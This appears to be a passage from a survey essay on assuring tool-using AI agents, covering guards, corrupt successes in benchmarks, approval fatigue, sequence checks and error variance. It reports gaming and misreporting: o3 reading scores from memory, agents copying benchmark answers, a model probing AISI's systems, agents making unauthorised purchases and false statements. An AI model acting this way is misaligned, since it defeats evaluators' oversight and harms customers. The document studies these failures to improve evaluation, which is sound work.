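| LeanGuard, read-only | Harmless tasks in a security test, five Qwen models | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Blocking forbidden changes can raise task success because those changes often ruin the task as well. Soteria's plan also guides the agent, which probably explains part of its large gain on the airline tasks. Letting agents read records but not change them produced the worst result in the table. It cut the success of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also stopped most of the useful work. Any limit can become perfectly safe but useless in this way. For example, Baheri and Wei's shield could always meet its target by allowing the agent only to stop.

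Language models make less reliable guards than fixed rules do. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had two small models check their own proposed actions against the policy. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation, often because they invented customer IDs to get past authentication. After the guard blocked an action, the agents went on to complete the task in at most 21% of runs. Checking at least doubled the text the models processed. The design also placed no firm limit on the agents' actions, because after three refusals the software carried out the last proposal anyway.

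### Harms with no measurable state

Barrier functions require a numerical measure and rules require recorded facts, so both can miss harm done through what an agent says. If the refund agent falsely tells a customer that the law gives them no right to a refund, the budget and the payment records don't change. Sankar and colleagues observed this weakness in their security test, where attacks that did their harm through the agent's reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with the guard, compared with 41.0% without it. Reddy and colleagues restrict their method to rules that software can check from the current records and the proposed call.

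Designers can turn some vague requirements into recorded facts. It is hard to judge from a conversation whether the customer agreed, but LeanGuard's design has the customer confirm the exact action on a separate screen, and the confirmation works only once. Confirmation wouldn't help with a misleading explanation of the law, for which the shop needs other evidence, such as human review of a sample of conversations. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) limits the word "certified" to fixed conditions or stated statistical assumptions, and says it doesn't mean safety in general.

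Supporters can reply that a limit is useful even if it doesn't prevent every harm. It can support the part of a safety case that covers payments, deletions and access to private records. Many of the harms from these actions are irreversible, so preventing them makes sense even if the shop has to handle misleading replies another way.

### When stopping is unsafe

Baheri and Wei assume that the agent can always stop safely and hand over to a person. That assumption is reasonable for a refund request that can wait until morning. But an agent that stops after cancelling a customer's flight but before booking a new one may leave the customer stranded. An aircraft can't simply stop in mid-air. In the swarm simulations, robots that shut down became obstacles for the others.

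Engineers therefore have to treat the fallback as part of the system and collect evidence for it. For the flight change, the booking software could hold the new seat before cancelling the old one, so that a stop at any point leaves the customer with a flight. LeanGuard addresses a related problem by recording each permitted call before it runs. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether a payment went through, the guard doesn't automatically repeat it. Such measures make stopping safer, but they can't help if every available action is dangerous. The system has to avoid reaching that situation, which is why the switch in a Simplex design acts early.

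### Errors in the model of the world

A guard has to predict what an action will do, so its guarantee depends on an accurate model of the world, as do the worst-case proofs for planning agents. Baheri and Wei's guarantee, for example, requires the chosen facts to include everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. When they deliberately left out whether the agent had received confirmation, a statistical test detected the omission, but they stress that passing the test doesn't prove the chosen facts are complete.

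Engineers can allow for errors of a known maximum size. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) shows that such an error adds only a limited amount to the region where the system may end up. Suppose h is a robot's distance from a line, g is 0.2 and each prediction of that distance may be wrong by up to 1 centimetre. The robot can then cross the line by at most 1/0.2 = 5 centimetres, so its designers can draw the line 5 centimetres in front of the wall. This margin doesn't allow for errors that nobody has thought of.

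The facts can also change after the guard has checked them. A customer may lose the right to a refund between the check and the payment, for instance because the bank has already returned the money. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) proposes tying each permission to the exact action and the facts that justified it, and checking both again at the moment of execution. In one experiment, this stopped all 4,403 actions whose justification no longer held and let through all 5,899 that were still valid.

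People must also write the rules and keep them up to date. *NOMOS* (2026) warns that hand-written checks only move the bottleneck from the AI model to the person who maintains the policy. Formalising the policy for each of its benchmarks took a few hours, and some rules needed correction during the audit of the results. A real company's policies would probably take longer. Still, the model needed to support a limit can be much simpler than one that predicts what the agent will do. To keep refunds within $1,000, the shop needs an accurate balance and control over every payment, but it doesn't need to know what customers will write or how the agent will answer them.

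## Failures that outcome scores hide

Judging the refund agent by its outcomes requires deciding what an outcome includes. The simplest test compares the shop's records at the end of a run with the correct ones. Suppose the agent opens an order without authenticating the customer, says the money will arrive in two days when it will take ten, and then refunds the right amount. The run counts as a success because the records are correct. A run that reaches the required end state but breaks a mandatory rule on the way is a *corrupt success*.

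### How many successes are clean

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how common such runs are in τ-bench, the benchmark that introduced pass^k. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as agents for an airline and an online shop. GPT-4.1 played the customers, and each agent attempted every task four times.

Procedure-aware evaluation assesses an agent's run on four axes. *Utility* is whether the agent completed the task by the benchmark's criteria. *Efficiency* is how much time, text and how many tool calls it needed. *Interaction quality* is how well it served the customer, and *procedural integrity* is whether it followed the rules and made accurate statements.

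Six of the checks act as gates. Four concern integrity:

- The agent's actions must comply with the company's policy.
- What it says about the policy must be correct.
- What it claims to have done must match its tool calls.
- The prices, dates and other data it gives must match what the tools returned.

The other two gates require the agent to respect the customer's stated wishes and to answer every direct question or explain why it can't. Each gate is worth 1 if the agent passes and 0 if it fails. The evaluators multiply the benchmark's score, also 1 or 0, by all six gate values, so failing any gate makes the final score 0, however fast or polite the agent was.

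| Agent | Success rate | Clean success rate | Share of successes that were corrupt | Four successes in a row | Four clean successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
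| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

In the shop, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking but had fewer clean successes. A company choosing between them by the ordinary score would have picked the agent that broke more rules.

The gates count all violations equally, although some were much worse than others. In one successful run, Mistral-Large-3 charged a customer $209 after the customer had agreed to pay $69. In another, Kimi-K2-Thinking said a flight left at 5 p.m. when the booking system showed 11 p.m. Other runs failed a gate because the agent transferred a customer to an employee unnecessarily or left out an exception when it explained a rule. All three models had perfect scores for protecting personal data and for referring to the right account.

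GPT-5 made most of these judgements, including those about its own runs. Cao and colleagues checked 150 of them at random and agreed with 89%. They also reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94–95% for each model. False alarms therefore seem fairly rare, but we can't tell from these checks how many violations GPT-5 missed. Some confirmed cases were not the agent's fault. In four of Mistral-Large-3's runs, the simulation ended the conversation before the agent could do what it had promised.

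*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) found violations in an even larger share of successful runs, using a tool called AgentPex. A language model turns the agent's instructions into a list of rules. For one airline task, the list had 68 rules about what the agent may say and 36 about the order of its steps. A model then checks the record of each run against the rules. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had a perfect score, 48 contained at least one violation.

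That figure sounds worse than it is. In 449 of this model's 723 violations, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool at the same time, which the instructions forbade but which is unlikely to hurt anyone. AgentPex also flagged the agent for telling a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", because the agent wasn't supposed to make subjective comments.

Other violations could do harm. In 30 cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped a required check, such as looking up a booking again to confirm that a cancellation had gone through. o4-mini changed accounts without authenticating the customer in seven cases. These counts include unsuccessful runs. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that designers have no clear way to separate instructions an agent must obey from advice. Without that distinction, 48 out of 58 is at most an upper limit on the share of corrupt successes that the tool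 could detect.

### Success by a forbidden route

An agent can also get the right result in a way that makes the test useless as evidence. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the companion website to the work of Rabanser and colleagues, describes three ways the team's own agents could access GAIA's answers.

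The input file for each question also contained the answer. The software gave the agent only the part it needed, but the agent could access the folder that held the whole file. The paths of attached files included the benchmark's name, which revealed what to search for. Copies of the answers were also online, and in many cases the agent went straight to one. The team removed the answers from the files, hid the name and blocked common sites that host the benchmark.

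An answer copied from one of these sites is still correct, so the score accurately records what happened. But it is a misleading forecast of performance at work, where people's questions don't come with an answer file.

Evaluators say an agent is *reward hacking* when it raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the measurement instead of doing the intended task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3. In one, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's code found the correct result in the scoring software's memory, returned it, and prevented the software from timing the program properly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan was what the user had intended, and it answered no every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

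How often o3 engaged in reward hacking depended heavily on the test. METR found it in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks, but in every run of one AI research task. One possible reason is that o3 could read the entire scoring code in the research tasks. Because rates vary so much, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that evaluators report whether the agent could inspect the tests, how many independent runs they made, how they decided what counted as a hack, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

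The problem has persisted in newer models. METR (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of the seemingly successful runs on its longest tasks. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined security tests of 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. It found that every model sometimes attempted to cheat, although more capable models didn't clearly do so more often. Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was not a reliable check, since they described it as wrong less than half the time.

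Estimates of how far cheating distorts scores differ widely. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed older runs in late 2025 and judged successful cheating to be relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common. For example, o3 copied from a later version of the software in only 2 of 498 repair tasks. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, examined 731 runs by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8 Max. In 57% of them, the agent had found the published repair online and reproduced it almost word for word.

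The tests differed, so these figures don't show that newer models cheat more. A programmer at work might also look for an existing fix, and usually nobody would mind. But a test that allows this mostly measures how well the agent finds known solutions, so a company with a bug that nobody has fixed before would learn little from the result.

### Side effects, near misses and delayed harm

A *side effect* is a change to the world that isn't part of the task, and an outcome score reflects it only if the specification names it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models looking for the answers to a security test broke into another company's systems, which did not improve their scores. Rabanser and colleagues mention that, in ordinary use, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, which someone who checked only whether the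 goods had arrived would have missed.

In a *near miss*, an agent does something dangerous but luck or a safeguard prevents the harm. AISI had one when it accidentally set a model an impossible task. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage, because the systems were well protected. An outcome score would not distinguish this run from any other failure, including one in which the agent gave up. Similarly, if the payment software at the refund desk blocks 50 forbidden refunds in a row, the final records are the same as if the agent had never tried to make them.

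Some harm appears only after the evaluation ends. In one of GPT-5's airline runs, a customer complained about a delay and wrongly claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which showed regular membership, but then transferred the customer to an employee and wrote "Gold member" in the note. The run got full marks because the benchmark checked only that the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. An employee who trusted the note might have paid compensation that the airline didn't owe.

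Averages can also bury rare but severe events. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They report it separately as

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation,

where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a moderate one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. They found that newer models broke fewer rules and that severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

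Even this score can hide how severe an agent's violations are. An agent with minor violations in 4% of its runs scores 0.99, and so does an agent with severe violations in 1%. Since no violation counts for more than 1, a badly wrong refund could weigh as much as a deleted customer database. Rabanser and colleagues also report how often violations of each severity occurred. A safety case would need those separate figures and enough test runs to find rare events.

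### Putting the rules into the outcome

People who would base assurance on reliable outcomes can accept all these examples and reply that the evaluators defined the outcome too narrowly. The shop could define an acceptable run as one that ends with the correct refund, without the agent making a false statement to the customer, skipping an identity check or changing anyone else's account. Corrupt successes would then count as failures. The agent could still take any route that the rules allow, and nobody would have to predict which one.

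This is a good reply, because checking steps afterwards is much easier than predicting them. But an evaluator who adopts the wider definition can no longer decide from the final records alone whether a run succeeded:

| Failure | What the evaluator needs to see |
|---|---|
| The agent refunds the wrong amount | The final payment records |
| It tells the customer the wrong departure time | Its messages and what the tools returned |
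| It opens an order before authenticating the customer | The order of its steps |
| It copies the answer to a test | Its steps and a rule about permitted sources |
| A safeguard blocks a forbidden payment | A log of blocked attempts |
| An employee later acts on a false note | The note and what happened after the run |

Detecting most of the failures in the table requires some or all of the trajectory. Cao and colleagues define a complete record as everything the agent saw and did at each moment, along with the customer's actions and the state of the system. Some benchmarks that score only outcomes are moving toward reviewing trajectories too. The Terminal-Bench team announced that an AI judge would review every passing run that developers submit to its leaderboard. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss cheating because it is infrequent.

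Reviewing every run need not be prohibitively slow or expensive. AgentPex took a little over two minutes and cost about two cents per run. Sharma and colleagues are more worried about *alert fatigue*, in which developers get so many trivial warnings that they miss the serious ones. An evaluator who defines the outcome to include every instruction would have this problem from the start.

Someone must also decide what goes on the list of rules. Cao and colleagues used the companies' written policies, while Sharma and colleagues had a model extract rules from the agent's instructions. Rabanser and colleagues chose four constraints themselves: no unauthorised changes, correct amounts, identity checks, and resistance to customers who try to get round the policy. The figures from these studies aren't directly comparable, partly because the studies used different lists to define failure. Cao and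 colleagues admit that their method misses unwritten norms that experts follow. A list may also lack rules against loopholes its writers don't know about. The Princeton team, for example, had to discover how its agents could reach the GAIA answers before it could stop them.

A list can also be wrong about what counts as a failure. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency asked for a cancellation, then a change of date and then insurance, none of which the policy allowed. GPT-5 refused all three and offered a new booking, which the policy did allow. The customer accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could make the booking, and the run got full marks. Making the booking would have scored zero, because the benchmark treated any change to the database as a failure. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found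 errors in them.

### Whether corrupt successes predict later harm

Wider definitions of the outcome are worth the effort only if the extra rules help predict harm. AgentPex provides some indirect evidence that they do. In about 68% of random pairs of one failed and one successful run, the failed run scored lower on following the rules about what to say, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But the judge read the same conversation in which the agent failed, so its scores may partly reflect the failure itself.

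Neither Cao and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues studied their agents in real use. A shop that uses such agents could run a better test by sorting successful runs into clean and corrupt ones as they happen, then counting the complaints, reversed payments and security incidents that result over the next several months. Difficult requests may lead to both more violations and more complaints, so the shop would have to compare runs of similar difficulty. It should also compare agents with equal success rates, to see whether those with more corrupt successes later cause serious incidents more often. Serious incidents are rare, so several companies might have to pool their records.

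If corrupt successes led to more incidents, a safety case based only on final records would understate the risk. If they didn't, supporters of reliable outcomes could fairly say that the extra checks add little. The answer may well differ by rule. Skipped identity checks might predict fraud while messages sent alongside tool calls predict nothing, in which case the shop could keep the first rule in its definition of success and drop the second.

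## Failures that step-by-step checks hide

Harm can also come from a run in which every step is acceptable. Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent pay up to $5,000 at a time without asking a manager. The agent orders a machine that costs $24,000, and the supplier sends five invoices for $4,800 each. Every payment is below the limit, matches an invoice and goes to an approved supplier, so all five pass a check on single payments, and the company buys a $24,000 machine without a manager's approval.

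### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, call this kind of failure perhaps the most fundamental challenge in securing agents. In two of their examples, it happens without anyone attacking or tricking the agent. An agent that manages a 5G network repeatedly takes a little capacity from the share reserved for public safety. Each change passes its own check, but together they make the service miss its required recovery time. A clinical agent brings forward several hospital discharges, each of them justified, that together break a rule about how long patients must stay under observation.

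These examples are hypothetical, and Lotfi and colleagues don't measure how often such failures happen. They attribute these failures to guards that check each action without tracking earlier ones. A guard that adds up payments to the same supplier would stop the purchasing agent at the second invoice.

Tracking totals across an agent's steps doesn't catch failures that depend on where information came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong, and a check can only discover what the file contains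 by looking at the earlier steps.

In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a similar failure "permission laundering". An agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary outside the company, while passing each tool's permission check. Their remedy attaches a list of allowed destinations to every piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to destinations on both lists. If a contract may go only to the legal team and a press release may go anywhere, a summary of both may go only to the legal team. The method needs accurate descriptions of the tools and covers only data movements that the software can detect.

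The same problem arises between agents. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property *compositional* if a group of agents has it whenever each member has it alone. The paper proves that safety is not compositional by constructing pairs of agents that are each safe on every input when run alone but unsafe together. For instance, one agent might copy card numbers into an internal folder while another publishes whatever is in that folder. An assessor therefore has to examine the two agents as one system.

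### Accidents in which no component failed

Engineers knew about this kind of failure long before AI agents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a theory of accidents to account for it. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson argues that new technology is changing how accidents happen, so engineers need explanations that go beyond assigning blame. In the introduction to the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson adds that unsafe interactions can cause an accident even when no component has failed. On this view, safety depends on controlling the whole system, and reliable parts don't guarantee that control.

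The analysis starts from a control loop, which Thomas (2024) describes in training slides on the method. A *controller*, such as a person or a program, takes actions that affect a process and receives feedback about it. It uses the feedback to form a *process model*, its beliefs about the state of the process, and chooses its next action based on those beliefs. If the beliefs are wrong, the controller may choose an action that suits the situation it believes it is in but not the actual one.

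NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in December 1999 even though its legs, sensors and software all did what their specifications required. The lander was supposed to switch off its engines when sensors in its feet detected the ground. As Thomas explains, the legs unfolded as planned during the descent, and the sensors picked up the vibration, which their design specification allowed. The software apparently treated this brief signal as a landing and switched off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres above the surface. The software's requirements did not include ignoring false signals from the unfolding legs.

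Analysts use Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for such problems before an accident. They list the losses they want to prevent and draw the control loops. For each control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, take it, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Then they look for beliefs and feedback that could lead the controller to behave in those dangerous ways.

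Suppose an agent sends a customer a $40 refund, but the payment service takes an hour to record it. A minute later, the agent checks for the refund, doesn't find it, and pays again. The agent followed its instructions and the payment service worked as designed, yet the customer received $80. A "pending" status in the payment records would give the agent the feedback it needs. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* argues that thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accidents, even in systems too complex for anyone to predict every scenario.

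### Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in June 1996. Its navigation unit used software from Ariane 4, including a routine for aligning the sensors before launch. The routine was required to run until about 40 seconds into the flight because this had made it easier to restart the countdown after a late hold on Ariane 4, but it had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5.

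The routine converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had left this conversion unprotected to save computing capacity, because the value could not get that large on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, and the value exceeded the limit. The navigation computer reported the error and shut down, as its specification required. The backup computer ran the same software and had shut down a moment earlier. The main flight computer then read the error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side.

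The failure was repeatable. Feeding Ariane 5's planned trajectory into the navigation unit would have made both computers shut down, and the official inquiry concluded that engineers could have run such a test on the ground. But the unit's requirements did not include the new trajectory.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and it could act again seconds after the pilots had countered it. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

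Unlike in the Ariane 5 accident, a component supplied false data in these crashes, but MCAS responded to the data as specified. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator without simulating a false sensor reading. The test pilots therefore did not face the additional alarms that a false reading sets off. A simulator test with a faulty sensor and ordinary airline crews could have revealed the danger, and so could a hazard analysis of how MCAS would respond to false feedback.

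Checking code against its requirements, as DO-178C demands, is a poor way to find such faults because the requirements themselves were wrong. A record of good outcomes would not have been enough either, since the 737 MAX had carried passengers for more than a year before the first crash. Catching the faults behind both accidents required tests of the whole system in the conditions that later proved fatal. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors, lets MCAS act only once per event, and never lets it push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. This last limit is an invariant because it holds regardless of the sensor readings.

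### What a fixed path costs

Ariane 4's routine was safe on the flights its engineers had planned for but dangerous on a different one. Any fixed procedure can fail like this when conditions change. In the earlier example, reversing a card charge works in 70% of attempts and a bank transfer in 80%. Suppose the shop prescribes trying a card reversal up to five times, and 5% of customers have since closed their card accounts. Reversals never work for these customers, so the procedure succeeds only about 94.8% of the time. An agent that switches to bank transfers after one failed reversal would succeed about 99.9% of the time with the same maximum number of attempts.

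The shop could write this switch into the procedure, and should if it knows about the closed accounts. But it can prepare only for changes somebody has foreseen. Each new branch also needs testing, and more branches make it harder to predict which steps the agent will take.

Strict rules can also block good solutions. In the airline tests described earlier, for example, the baggage check was almost always wrong when it blocked a call. An assessor who counts only prevented violations would miss these errors.

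### People who approve every step

Many companies have a person approve an agent's actions instead of specifying them in advance. This gives the agent more freedom, but it leads to *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which is about its programming agent, uses the term to mean that people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

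Anthropic ran this study to justify a change to its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Since that check also reviews individual actions, the study is evidence against relying on people to check each step, not against step checks in general.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Hossain and colleagues had 80 people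 each judge requests on one of four screens, which showed different amounts of information.

| Study | What the reviewers saw | Dangerous or unauthorised requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The usual request for each command | 86% |
| Yan | A plain description of every action | 40% |
| Yan | A plain description where their own rules said "ask" | 67% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description of the action | 55% |
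| Hossain and colleagues | The exact tool call | 43% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The call, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% |

The studies used different tasks, so results can be compared fairly only within each study. In Yan's study, participants with standing rules saw fewer requests, 10.9 instead of 18 on average, but approved more of the unauthorised ones. So fatigue from too many requests can't be the whole explanation. Some participants may have liked what the assistant offered to do. For example, most people in every group let it call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

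Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers need to see the earlier steps. But the last improvement, from 33% to 24%, could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, researchers would need roughly 450 unsafe requests per screen, even if every decision were independent, and this study had 120. Reviewers also took longer with the best screen. Their median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the short description, so 100 requests a day would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. Reviewers would probably pay less attention in ordinary work, where nearly all requests are harmless, than in the study, where half were malicious.

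Reports from actual use show similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request did not show what the command would do. For example, a user who approves an installation script also approves whatever code it contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that software workers who keep approving requests may do so out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. One worker refused several requests, then saw the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

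Reviewers might also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text more accurately also reason better without writing their reasoning down, which weakens checks that rely on reading it. Later training can also give models more control over what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI considers its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

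### Checking sequences instead of single steps

Supporters of step checks can still keep them, because software can judge each step in light of everything before it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent made from which data. It detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20% without its record of what had accumulated. When the monitor could also block actions, one agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104.

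Similarly, *ToolGuardian* reports that without its rules about where data comes from and where it goes, the system still judged single calls correctly but missed dangerous combinations of calls. People may also pay more attention to whole sequences than to single steps. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, although they may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

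Sequence checks also have limits. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when part of the record was missing. Giving an AI reviewer more steps to read may not help either. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tested language models that reviewed an agent's actions before execution, and found that longer sequences made them reject more without making them better at telling good actions from bad ones. Software that tracks a few specific facts, such as total spending or a file's origin, therefore looks more promising than a reviewer that reads more steps.

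Supporters of step checks can also reply that a wrong specification would defeat any method. The 737 MAX partly supports this, since Boeing did test how pilots would respond but chose the wrong test conditions. Outcome tests are still less vulnerable, because "the rocket reaches orbit" is much easier to specify correctly than thousands of detailed requirements. Testing that outcome can also expose mistakes in the detailed requirements, as long as the test uses the rocket's real trajectory.

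### Trials that could settle the matter

Researchers could compare these approaches directly by applying them to the same tasks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close. In the study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person worked both with checks at selected points and with a single check at the end. Checking at selected points reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. It shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but lengthened them by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

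Zhou and colleagues measured time and preferences but not harm. Participants could always send the agent back to redo its work, which is impossible after an agent has paid a stranger or deleted a database. They also compared two schedules for human checks, so we can't tell from their results whether an automated check would do better.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a useful design for separating such effects. In one experiment on AI-assisted social science, the researchers turn human approval on or off and, independently, use either fixed or AI-written data processing. They run each combination ten times on each of two datasets, for 80 runs in total. A trial for agents could similarly turn on or off human approval of each step, automated checks on sequences and a check of the final result, giving eight combinations, including one with no checks.

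The tasks should contain three kinds of planted faults: a single forbidden step, permitted steps that add up to a violation, and a mistake in the specification. Faults should be rare and sessions long, so that approval fatigue can develop. Researchers would record the harmful results, the harmless tasks completed and the time reviewers spent. They would also need to record how much irreversible harm the agent had done before each check caught it, because a check at the end might detect every wrong payment too late to recover any of the money.

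If sequence checks caught the combined violations about as often as outcome checks did, the strongest objection to judging agents by their steps would be much weaker. If only outcome checks revealed the mistakes in the specification, a safety case would need them, however thorough its step-by-step checks were.

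## Whether agents fail at random or systematically

Suppose two refund agents each get 10% of requests wrong. The first makes its mistakes at random, so every request has a 10% chance of going wrong. The second always mishandles refunds to gift cards, which make up 10% of requests, and gets everything else right. If the shop can spot a wrong result before any money moves and gives the agent up to three attempts, the first agent fails on only one request in 1,000. The second still fails on one in ten, because it gets gift card refunds wrong on every attempt.

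Retries, voting and repeated tests all depend on a new attempt having a fresh chance of success. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a voting scheme, lists independent errors as its first assumption. Repeating an ordinary kettle refund 100 times will almost certainly expose the first agent but never the second. To catch the second, the tester has to think of testing gift cards.

Judging agents by outcomes works well when errors are random, because people can measure them and reduce them by repetition. If an agent keeps making the same mistake, engineers can reproduce it, which favors requiring predictable steps. A cap on payments limits the harm from both kinds of error, but only the harm it covers. Outcome-based assurance has the most difficulty with an agent that consistently pursues the wrong aim, such as getting five-star ratings, because every retry and every copy has the same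 aim.

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes a lithium-ion task in which all five runs of a basic version of the agent contained errors that left plausible but wrong results, so a user who repeated the task would not have found a correct run among them. In a copper task with stronger models, by contrast, the only two errors were crashes, which the agent could notice and recover from.

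### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random. They gave a model the same question many times and used a standard tool from statistics. *Bias* is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one. *Variance* is how widely the answers scatter around their own average. For squared errors,

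average squared error = bias² + variance.

The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose the correct refund is $40. One agent pays $28 half the time and $36 the other half. Another pays $28 or $44 equally often. Both are off by $12 in half of their runs and by $4 in the rest, so both have an average squared error of (144 + 16)/2 = 80. The split is the opposite, however:

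| | Pays $28 or $36 | Pays $28 or $44 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment | $32 | $36 |
| Bias² | 64 | 16 |
| Variance | 16 | 64 |
| Share of error due to variance | 20% | 80% |
| Squared error after averaging four independent proposals | 68 | 32 |
| Squared error after averaging a very large number | 64 | 16 |

Averaging several proposals before paying helps the second agent far more, because it reduces only the variance.

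### Longer runs and more random errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all now old. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and AI safety, and fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench). The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question in most experiments. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured error by comparing probabilities instead of squaring distances, but other measures gave similar results. For the bug fixes, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

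In every setting, the share of error due to variance rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half had a clearly higher share of error due to variance, although both halves were about equally accurate.

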